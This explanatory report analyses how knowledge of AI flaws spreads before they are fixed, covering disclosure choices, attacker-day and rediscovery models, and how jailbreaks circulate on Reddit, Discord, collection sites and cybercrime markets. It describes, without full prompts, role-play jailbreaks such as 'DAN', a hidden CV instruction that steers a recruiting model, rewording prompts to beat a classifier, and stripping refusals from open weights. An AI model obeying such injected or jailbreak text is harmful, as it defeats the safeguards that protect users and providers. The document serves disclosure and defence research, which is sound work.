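# How knowledge of an AI flaw spreads among attackers and defenders before it is fixed

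## AI flaws and the period before they are fixed

A flaw in an AI system is a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate the system's safety or security policy. The person who finds one may be a researcher, a curious user or a criminal. The provider is the organisation that runs or publishes the system and can change it, and some time usually passes between the discovery of a flaw and the provider making it unusable. Meanwhile, other people may find the flaw themselves, read about it on a forum, buy the details, or work it out from traces of its use. The harm depends a good deal on who learns of the flaw, in what order, and what each of them expects the others to do. Most of the ideas for studying this period come from two older fields: computer security, where people have long argued over when to publish software bugs, and game theory, the part of economics that studies situations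 in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose.

The definition of a flaw is deliberately broad. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common system of reporting AI flaws, include violations of both written and unwritten policies, and they require neither malice nor actual harm. They reserve "incident" for a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A narrower definition of a flaw would leave out much of what attackers use, because many companies do not treat every AI flaw as a security matter. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. The rate at which policies accepted reports was 71% for prompt injection but only 27% for jailbreaking.

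### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and software bugs

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a chatbot trained not to swear may swear when a user asks it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes this kind of role-play in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Other listed techniques include using Pig Latin or Morse code and automatically searching for strings of text that defeat a refusal.

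Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the AI company's account of a jailbreak of its model Fable 5, sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets through requests that the safeguards refused only as an extra precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests to one model but may fail on every other model. NIST calls an attack that carries over from one model to another "transferable". Longpre and colleagues use "universal" differently, writing of "universal flaws" that affect many systems at once.

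Prompt injection occurs when text that an application should treat only as content works as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter's software uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system he had no access to. David C explains that, unlike a database, which can keep commands separate from data, a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing inside it enforces the boundary.

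Specialists disagree over whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, classes it as one in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its widely used list of security risks. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls the same classification in an earlier edition of NIST's catalogue a mistake. Separating the two helps in studying how flaws are fixed, because the user who types a jailbreak is the attacker, whereas the user in the CV case is the recruiter, who is the victim.

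Ordinary software bugs sit in the code around the model, such as the login page, the database of past conversations or the library that loads the model file. A chat service might store pages carelessly and show one customer the titles of another customer's conversations about sourdough. The same bug could occur in a webmail service, because AI products are software, as NIST points out, and inherit software's weaknesses. Flaws in the model itself are different, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a model, so its flaws are often harder to pin down, though they can be easy to exploit. For example, an engineer can't trace the swearing pirate to a line of code, as they could with the sourdough leak.

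The power to repair differs accordingly. Whoever maintains the faulty code can patch a software bug, and if the code runs on customers' machines, each customer then has to install the patch. Jailbreaks fall mainly to the provider of the model, since prevention, in OWASP's view, takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The provider can also add a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, hold that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that the trouble lies earlier, in the lack of a safe and reliable way to tell them. (How long such a fix lasts is a separate matter.)

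Model providers and application developers share responsibility for preventing prompt injection. The provider can train the model to rank its operator's instructions above anything in the content it reads, while the developer decides what the model can access. David C puts more trust in the developer's part. He recommends that a model processing text from a stranger hold no more privileges than the stranger does. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way good database practice eliminated SQL injection, a related, older attack in which an attacker slips commands into a form field. A fix for prompt injection may therefore stop one attack and leave the general weakness in place.

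### Hosted models and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds. A provider that hosts a model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests to those computers over the internet. One change on those computers alters the model for every user at once.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Willison's *13th June 2026* (2026) describes a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and an error message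 at 6:59, a little over four and a half hours after the order reached the company. Anthropic didn't suspend the model to repair the flaw, but it used the same control over the model to deploy a repair. When the model came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused more refusals of harmless programming requests, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported.

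Other providers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can release a corrected version, but they cannot change or delete the copies on other people's machines. Anyone who controls the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals, which NIST lists as an attack. After a US government evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, advised organisations that receive flaw reports to account for modified copies that nobody controls.

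When a model's weights are published, a fix protects only the copies whose users install it, and their willingness to do so depends on the kind of flaw. A company that runs an open model in its recruitment software wants protection from prompt injection and will probably install the better version. Someone who jailbreaks their own copy wants the flaw, so they have little reason to install the fix. Open models also affect the security of closed ones, because attackers can study published weights at leisure, and NIST notes that attacks developed this way can transfer to models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface.

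### From discovery to full protection

Six events mark the life of a flaw.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| First discovery | Someone, friendly or hostile, finds the flaw |
| First attacker's knowledge | Someone willing to misuse the flaw learns of it, and the exposure window opens |
| Report | The provider hears of the flaw from a finder |
| Public disclosure | Anyone who looks can learn of the flaw |
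| Fix | The provider releases a change that stops the flaw from working |
| Full protection | The change covers every user, and the exposure window closes |

The order of events varies. If an attacker discovers the flaw, the exposure window opens at once. If a researcher discovers it and no attacker ever learns of it, the window never opens, but the researcher cannot count on this because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, which is known as rediscovery. A provider sometimes learns of a flaw from an attack and never receives a report. Disclosure can also come first. Many finders post jailbreaks straight to social media, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find. When a flaw affects several companies' models, it may have to be reported to each company separately, because a company that receives a report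 does not pass it on by default.

The gap between a fix and full protection can be almost zero for a hosted model but very long for conventional software. *Windows of Vulnerability*, a study of such software, describes organisations that test every patch before installing it, others that install patches when they get round to it, and some that never install them.

Zero-day exploitation is the use of a flaw before its public disclosure, and n-day exploitation is its use afterwards. A provider can prevent n-day exploitation of a hosted model by repairing it before disclosure, as long as the fix works. For a model whose weights have been published, the n-day period has no natural end.

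Someone who finds a flaw and wants to limit the damage has to choose whom to tell. Under secrecy, the public never hears of the flaw, and sometimes the provider doesn't either. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the provider first and the public later, usually after a fix or at a deadline. Those who know keep quiet for an agreed period, called the embargo. In immediate disclosure, the provider, users and attackers all get the details on the same day. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) that secrecy was the norm in the early years of computing. He thought supporters of secrecy and supporters of full disclosure both wanted to minimize the danger over the life of a flaw, and disagreed only about how to do it.

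### Attacker-days

Schneier had already described that goal in Crypto-Gram (2000), using a graph of danger over time. At one stage, the number of people able to exploit the flaw grows exponentially. After a patch is released, the danger shrinks as people install it, but never quite reaches zero. A responsible professional should try to reduce the area under the curve.

Attacker-days make the vertical axis countable. They are the number of attackers able to use a flaw, summed over the days on which they can use it. If N(t) is the number of such attackers on day t, and the exposure window lasts T days, then

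attacker-days = N(1) + N(2) + … + N(T).

Ten attackers who can use a flaw for 30 days make 300 attacker-days, while 500 attackers who can use it for only 2 days make 1,000. By this measure, the second case is more than three times worse, even though the window is fifteen times shorter. To bring the larger group down to 300 attacker-days, the provider would have to shut it out in 0.6 of a day, a little over 14 hours. Much of the argument about disclosure is about this tradeoff between how many attackers can use a flaw and how long they can use it. Secrecy keeps the number of attackers low. Publicity raises it, but can still reduce the total attacker-days if it alarms the provider into fixing the flaw fast enough.

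The attacker-day total includes only people who can use the flaw, so those who knew the jailbreak added nothing to it while Fable 5 was offline. The total also doesn't reflect the legitimate work that people couldn't do with the model during that time.

Attacker-days also count all attackers equally, regardless of their skill or the harm they intend. Fifty people who want a chatbot to swear add fifty attacker-days each day, while one capable person who wants to break into a hospital's network adds one. A draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, accounts for some of these differences. Two of its four criteria, how easily someone can obtain the technique and how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, affect how many attackers there will be. The other two, how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools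 and across how many tasks it works, affect what an attacker can do in a day. By these criteria, the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor according to Anthropic's assessment of its own product, which reported that every model tested, several of them much weaker, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report.

Nobody can observe the curve directly either. *Windows of Vulnerability* gives two reasons from conventional software: most organisations prefer not to report break-ins, and it is often impossible to establish how an intruder took over a machine. Attacker-days are therefore more useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions than as a statistic to collect.

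### What attackers know and expect of one another

The shape of the curve depends on what attackers decide to do, and they decide with poor information. They may not know whether a jailbreak still works, how many others have it, or whether the provider has noticed. Economists call a piece of imperfect information a signal. A private signal reaches only one party, such as an attacker who tries a jailbreak five times and sees it work twice. A public signal reaches everybody, and everybody knows that the others have it too. A post on a busy forum claiming that the jailbreak works is a public signal among its readers. It gives each of them evidence about whether the jailbreak works and about what the other readers now believe.

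Attacks are strategic complements when the attacks of others make attacking more attractive. This may happen when there is so much misuse that the provider's staff are too busy to pursue any one attacker. Attacks are strategic substitutes when the attacks of others make attacking less attractive. This can happen with a jailbreak, because every use raises the chance that the provider notices and repairs the flaw. Both effects can apply to the same flaw, and which is stronger is an empirical question.

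An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by deviating alone. When everyone drives on the same side of the road, no driver gains by switching, so everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. An equilibrium need not be good for the people in it. When a whole concert audience stands, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing, although they would see just as well if they all sat. Attackers whose attacks are complements can face a choice like that of the drivers, in which each attacks if he expects the others to attack and holds back if he expects them to hold back.

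## How likely attackers are to find the same flaw independently

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until an attacker rediscovers it. If rediscovery is rare, publishing the details would mostly help attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves. If it is common, attackers will find the flaw anyway, and staying silent only keeps the provider from learning about it.

American intelligence and police agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them, and officials decide whether to disclose a flaw through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) calls the chance of rediscovery an important factor in that decision, since a rival who finds the same flaw can use it against US citizens. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk on her research at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, Ablon says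 that the case for disclosure is stronger the more an adversary's stock of flaws overlaps with the government's own.

### A constant-rate model

Suppose that a rival searches at a steady pace and has a constant rate λ, per year, of finding a particular flaw. In a short slice of time dt he finds it with probability λdt and misses it with probability 1 − λdt. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the slices up to time t gives exp(−λt). If several rivals search independently, the chance that all of them miss is the product of their separate chances, which is exp(−Λt), where Λ is the sum of their rates. The chance that at least one rival has found the flaw by time t is therefore

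P(t) = 1 − exp(−Λt).

If each rival has a rate of 0.001 a year, 50 rivals give a Λ of 0.05 and 5,000 give a Λ of 5. The middle column of the table shows 90 days, a common deadline in coordinated disclosure.

| Λ (per year) | 7 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 12% | 39% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 71% | 99% |

If Λ is 0.05, a finder can give the provider three months to fix the flaw with little risk that an attacker finds it first. If Λ is 5, an attacker will probably find it within those three months, and even a one-week deadline leaves a risk of about one in eleven.

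### Measurements from conventional software

Ablon and her colleague Andy Bogart studied 207 exploits (working attack programs) and the flaws behind them, using records from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group, code-named BUSBY, which served as a stand-in for a government's hackers. To measure rediscovery, the researchers counted how many of the group's flaws other people had found and disclosed by the end of a set interval. They then removed those flaws, let the stock build up again, and repeated the count. The median share found and disclosed by others was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. Over the full 14 years, 40% of the flaws became public.

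*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), a study of schemes that pay outsiders for reporting bugs, cites this climb as a reason to take rediscovery more seriously over long periods. The 40% figure understates the chance that others will find a given flaw within 14 years, because the group kept adding flaws throughout and the later ones had far less time to surface. The 90-day figure may also be too low, because a median can fail to reflect the occasional quarter in which several flaws came out at once.

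Herr and his co-authors went through the bug records of four open-source projects and counted the flaws that two or more separate parties had reported. They used only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium-severity flaws.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
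| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These counts have errors in both directions. The first version of the study overstated the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points, partly because Google's automatic testing system had filed duplicates of its own reports. The counts also miss some rediscoveries. They cover only the time between the first report and the patch, because people rarely report a bug once a patch is out, and they leave out criminals, who don't report the bugs they find. The records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one.

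Earlier estimates were lower. Herr and colleagues cite rates of just under 8% from Microsoft's security bulletins of 2002 to 2004 and 4.6% from an earlier study of Chrome.

### Why the estimates differ

RAND's data can yield a rediscovery rate of 1% or 40%, depending on the length of the window. Window length doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, though, because they still differ when the windows match. At three months, RAND's rate was 0.87%, while the other study's rates were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

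Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each source includes. The private group kept flaws that were good enough to build attacks on, whereas the public records include whatever anyone reported. Less serious flaws seem more likely to be found repeatedly. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty schemes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the most serious flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers.

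The studies also compare different searchers. In the public records, both finders are usually people who report bugs, and they often use the same tools, such as fuzzers, which feed junk data to software until something crashes. Two people who run similar fuzzers on Chrome may well hit the same crash. RAND compared a secretive group with everyone who publishes. According to Oyama and colleagues, RAND attributed its low rates partly to the two sides using different techniques to look for different flaws.

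Neither study measured how often a flaw held in secret by one party is also held in secret by a hostile one, which is what a finder most wants to know. Ablon acknowledges this and says that comparing several private collections would be ideal. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* likewise notes that critics are most concerned with a slightly different question from how often secret flaws become public. An attacker who finds a flaw and quietly uses it may not appear in either dataset.

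RAND's data fit the constant-rate model fairly well. The flaws had an average life of 6.9 years, and The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or longer. A constant rate with the same average would put those two marks at about two years and nine and a half years. (Some of these lives ended because a software upgrade happened to remove the flaw, so they are not a pure measure of rediscovery.)

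After one month, 13.9% of Android flaws had a second reporter. At a constant rate, that share would have reached 83% after a year, but it levelled off at 21.9%, because patches cut the reporting short and some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose that half of all flaws have a Λ of 5 and half have a Λ of 0.05. Rivals will find 36% of them in the first 90 days, but only 17% of the remainder in the next 90, because most of the easy ones will already have been found. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to any single flaw, and a flaw that took an afternoon to find is probably one of the easy ones.

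### Searchers who use the same AI models

For conventional software, Λ has probably risen since these studies. In *SoK*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe bugs at least a decade old in widely used code became several times more common. The survey notes that the usual 90-day deadline assumes a second discovery is unlikely, which looks less safe when many old bugs start to surface. These counts don't measure the rediscovery rate, though, because a bug needs only one finder to be disclosed.

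AI tools also undermine the assumption that rivals search independently. Imagine 20 attackers, each with a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw this month. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If they all run the same model and it always gives them the same results, the chance is only 10%, but if one finds the flaw, all 20 do. The expected number of finders is two in both cases, but the difference matters to someone who has already found the flaw and is deciding whether to keep quiet. If she found it with the same model the attackers use, all 20 will find it too.

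Real models fall between these extremes. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that human maintainers had fixed in 20 open-source projects, and had ten AI models search the code from before the fixes. When all nine runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found a bug, there was an 87% chance that another model also found it, compared with 5% when none of the runs did. If the models had picked at random among bugs of the same type, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% however many Luna runs found the bug. But only 57% of what one Luna run reported turned up in another given run, so even a single model finds some bugs nearly every time and many others only by luck.

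The overlap between AI and human searchers was much smaller. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed, although most of the other bugs the models reported were real. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade at the maintainers' current pace. A provider that relies on human reports may therefore leave unfixed the bugs that an attacker's AI model finds first. However, the study covers all kinds of bugs, and most are unrelated to security.

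Security flaws show a similar pattern in *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which five AI agents attacked 13 Android apps. The researchers identified 19 distinct flaws that the agents exploited. All five agents found the same four of these, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Each run allowed only one submission, which probably favoured the easiest flaw in each app. But when the agents had no source code, three of the five each found a flaw that no other agent found.

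Rediscovery was less common in an experiment with harder bugs. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether three other models could find six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The models succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts, even though they were told which file to read. Four of the successes were on one FreeBSD bug, in which the code copies data into a fixed-size space but lets the attacker choose the data's length. That mistake is visible in the file itself. No model found the OpenBSD bug. Finding it requires tracking how a list changes as network messages arrive.

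The total was low partly because of how the test was set up. Each stage of an attempt had at most 15 minutes, whereas Anthropic had described a larger search with many parallel workers. One of the models was also older than its label suggests, since the paper calls it Claude Opus 4.7 but lists an identifier dated May 2025. The result is still a reason not to assume that once one AI system finds a flaw, the rest will find it within days.

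People searching for flaws also influence one another. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in JavaScript packages, examined packages in which a new advisory reported the same class of flaw that an earlier patch had addressed. The median gap between the earlier advisory and the new one was 11 days for AI agents and tools, compared with years for established libraries. The two advisories did not necessarily describe the same bug, but one explanation for the short gap is that people now use AI to search code at scale and use published advisories to decide where to look.

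Duplicate reports to bounty schemes would be a more direct measure. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of one platform that gained many new searchers during the COVID-19 pandemic, where duplicates rose disproportionately. This is to be expected because a duplicate takes two finders, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. Ten searchers make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. The study's data predate current AI tools. Oyama and colleagues also give a more recent figure, a 334% rise in Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks, but it counts reports of all kinds, including worthless ones, and doesn't show how many describe the same bug.

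### Rediscovery of jailbreaks

No one has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. Records like those Herr and his co-authors used for browsers hardly exist for jailbreaks, because most vendors' policies don't accept jailbreak reports and many finders post straight to social media.

It is also harder to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. Suppose one user asks a chatbot to play a foul-mouthed pirate and another asks it to play a foul-mouthed parrot. The wording differs, but both use role-play. Almost no jailbreak is rediscovered word for word, though a great many people have discovered role-play as a technique. *PROBE* treated two bug reports as a match if fixing the cause of one would also resolve the other, and the same test could work for jailbreaks. The pirate and parrot prompts would then count as one flaw if a classifier trained to stop the first also stopped the second.

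By that test, Λ is probably high for simple jailbreaks. Anyone with a chat window and some patience can look for one without source code or programming skill, so there are far more potential rivals than for a browser bug. A universal jailbreak that gets past several layers of safeguards may be closer to the OpenBSD bug, which rivals missed even when they knew where to look.

### One jailbreak, several providers

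A jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on another's. For the second company, this has the same effect as having more people search its own model. Suppose that people discover jailbreaks of a certain kind on provider A's model at a rate Λ_A, and on provider B's at a rate Λ_B. If a jailbreak for A also works on B with probability q, and attackers try it there, then working jailbreaks for B appear at the rate

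Λ_B + qΛ_A.

If there are five similar providers, each with a rate of 1 a year, and q is 0.3, each provider faces a combined rate of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 a year. The chance that someone has a working jailbreak for its model within 90 days rises from 22% to 42%. These numbers are illustrative, and q will vary with the technique and each provider's safeguards. Jailbreaks that attackers develop on published weights add to the rate in the same way.

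If a jailbreak works on models from five companies and its finder reports it to only one of them, the other four may remain exposed to anyone who rediscovers it on any of the models.

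## How jailbreaks circulate in forums, chat groups and markets

Many people who use a jailbreak copied it from someone else. The author may first show it to a few people in a private chat group. One of them reposts it on a public forum, a website adds it to a collection, and somebody eventually builds a paid service around it. At each step, more people can use the jailbreak and the provider becomes more likely to notice it. Few jailbreaks go through all these steps, and some start partway through.

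The fullest record of jailbreak sharing covers 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts (the texts that users type into a model) shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three public discussion boards on Reddit, six Discord chat groups that people join through an invitation link, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way.

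### The people who write and share jailbreaks

In this sample, 803 accounts shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of them did so only once. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the sharing was the work of amateurs. A small core was more persistent: 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The busiest, on Discord, shared 36 in 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4. (One person can hold several accounts, and some of those who posted a jailbreak had probably copied it, so 803 is not a count of authors.)

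Readers far outnumber the people who post. The Reddit board r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time of the study, but only 183 accounts in the sample had shared jailbreaks there. By May 2025 the board had about 141,000 members, according to *Dark LLMs* (2025), a paper on models without effective safeguards. Joining takes one click, so membership is a poor measure of how many people are attacking a model.

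Most people who try jailbreaking don't seem to have serious harm in mind. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of ordinary chatbot users, found 168 men and 60 women who had tried it. Their reasons, of which they could give more than one, were to explore the chatbot's limits, to entertain themselves, and to get information it had refused to give. Among the men, 85 wanted the information, while 98 and 99 gave the other two reasons. Someone who wants refused information may only want a blunt answer to a medical question.

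### From private groups to collection sites

To trace how people copied and altered jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues compared the wording of all 1,405 and grouped similar ones. They call the resulting 131 groups "communities", though the groups consist of texts, not people. Most jailbreaks are hundreds of words long, and people are very unlikely to write the same text of that length independently, so a group that appears on several platforms is good evidence of copying. The method can't detect when someone copies only the idea, because a version written in new words starts a new group.

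About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine jailbreak prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small clusters in two places over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each larger cluster in seven places over 208 days. The researchers suggest that people repost and adapt jailbreaks that have proved effective, while the others soon disappear. That is plausible, but a cluster with more prompts will tend to involve more accounts and span a longer period whatever the reason for its size.

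The earliest large cluster consists of close variants of "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", which asks the model to play a character with no rules. It appeared on one Reddit board on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other boards and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the collection sites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared.

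Jailbreaks that began on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One cluster, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord users had asked one another in comments not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The delay was therefore probably at least partly deliberate, although one cluster isn't enough to tell how often such requests work.

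The collection sites became more important during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of the jailbreaks shared each month. From September, collection sites accounted for more than 75%. Users had begun to publish each jailbreak with a model to run it on, so visitors could use it without copying anything, and the forums increasingly advertised what was on the sites. But only one of the three sites contributed any jailbreaks dated after June, so the shift in this sample was to a single popular site. It may reflect that site's growth as much as the habits of people who share jailbreaks.

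### How long a shared jailbreak works

In 2023, a copied jailbreak had a good chance of working. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters with questions that OpenAI's policy forbade. GPT-3.5 answered 69% of the time on average, and nearly always with the most effective prompt. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

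These tests used versions of the two models from March 2023, so they show that an old prompt still worked on an old version. OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT that November, and about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time on it. The prompts stayed online, so a collection site can fill up with jailbreaks that no longer work, and visitors can't tell which they are without trying them. The new version's safeguard was fairly easy to get around. Rewording a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

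Participants in cybercrime forums later said that jailbreaks lasted a much shorter time. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on an archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions that touched on AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and read about 3,200 closely. One researcher looked through another 20,000. The team later extended the period to July 2026 and read 575 more.

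In 2023, participants in these forums were enthusiastic about AI and had some early success with jailbreaks. By late 2024, they were complaining that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Many reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek had lighter safeguards than the American ones. Others turned to models with published weights, on which a jailbreak keeps working indefinitely, but these models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

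Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder even when skilled people can get around them. They admit that this may seem a surprising result in a paper otherwise critical of the AI industry. However, their evidence is limited to what people chose to post, and nobody measured how long the jailbreaks kept working. Someone whose method has worked for six months has good reason not to mention it. The archive also leaves out invitation-only groups, and some users may have moved to Discord or Telegram. The researchers reply that if AI were making a large difference to cybercrime, AI-based tools and guides would have been for sale on the open forums, and they found very few.

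Sites that collect jailbreaks are much less useful when jailbreaks last only a week. If jailbreaks still reached these sites 23 days after they first appeared, as was typical in 2023, nearly all would have stopped working by then. Attackers would do better to follow the forums and chat groups where new jailbreaks first appear.

Between January and May 2025, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected jailbreaks for *PrompTrend* (2025) with software that monitored Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The software picked out posts by keyword and then used a language model to judge whether each was relevant. After removing unreadable files and near-duplicates, the team had 198 prompts, none of them from X. They rewrote each one in 71 ways, for example by translating it into French, and tried the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

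| Source | Prompts | Share of the total | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Overall, 2.0% of the tests produced clearly harmful output. The models refused in 52.9%, and in most of the rest they gave an ambiguous or partial answer. Gasmi and colleagues think Discord's prompts did best because its users can test and improve a jailbreak together in real time. But the differences between platforms are small, and the researchers did not observe anyone improving a prompt.

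This 2% isn't directly comparable with the 69% from 2023 because the two experiments measured different things. The earlier one used prompts from the most successful clusters, as originally written. The later one used whatever the software found and counted all 71 rewrites, many of which probably ruined a prompt that had worked before it was rewritten. An attacker also needs only one success and can keep trying.

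Jailbreaks may also have become less likely to work across different companies' models. In 2023, the best prompts, most of them written for ChatGPT, succeeded more than 90% of the time on four models from other organisations. In the 2025 tests, only 16.9% of the rewriting techniques succeeded more than 2% of the time on both companies' models. If so, a post about one company's model is less useful to people attacking another's, which lowers q in the previous section's formula. But the 2025 figure can't be used as a value for q, because it measures techniques rather than finished jailbreaks.

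*PrompTrend* also describes software designed to track how jailbreaks move between platforms, but the researchers did not have time to use it for this. The paper's example of such a path, from a forum through GitHub and Discord to Reddit, is made up. The study covers only public posts in English, and its numbers are not always consistent. It says at one point that 2,800 unique flaws qualified for detailed assessment but doesn't explain how these relate to the 198.

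### Reddit's ban

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 members. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that members got no warning. The notice on the closed board cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. X also changed its terms, effective 15 January 2026, to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Users who broke the rule could lose their accounts.

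There is little evidence of where the members went, and some probably lost interest. According to PiunikaWeb, Discord groups were filling up with former Reddit users, and some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single owner can remove them. But the article appeared within hours of the ban and gives no source or number for this. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in jailbreaks on cybercrime forums in the following months, but they did not study where the participants had come from.

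If many did move to Discord, attacker-days could rise or fall. A curious beginner can find a public board with a search engine but needs an invitation to a closed group, so fewer people will get hold of each jailbreak. But the provider's staff could also read the public board, and they may take longer to notice a jailbreak in a closed group, as seems to have happened with "Anarchy" in 2023.

### What sellers offer

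In most of the sales that Hughes and colleagues describe, the buyer gets a model's output or access to the model, and the seller keeps any jailbreak involved. This follows a pattern in the rest of cybercrime, where makers of attack tools found that running a tool for customers paid better than selling copies. A service suits jailbreak sellers especially well because they can charge a subscription, replace the jailbreak when it stops working, and hide its text from customers who might repost it.

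The best-known products are chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, often under the label "Dark AI". Sellers claimed to have retrained these models on hacking material. Until late 2024, sellers advertised new ones on most major cybercrime forums, and journalists and security companies wrote about them often, but forum users mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who had tried the chatbots often said they were not much use, and researchers found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with them.

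In 2024, people who said they were the developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot complained on a forum about how the media had treated them. They wrote that their product was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same or better results with a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak or with the free model they had used. The service closed soon after it opened.

Many of the services also share the same underlying systems. In 2023, Lin and colleagues' study *Malla* examined malicious services built on language models. According to Hughes and colleagues, the 212 services it covered relied on only eight underlying systems. The researchers had the services write malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites, and some of the code worked as a basic attack. Each system supported more than 26 services on average, so one change by a provider that hosts such a system could disable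 many sellers at once. The change would not affect sellers who run a model with published weights on their own computers.

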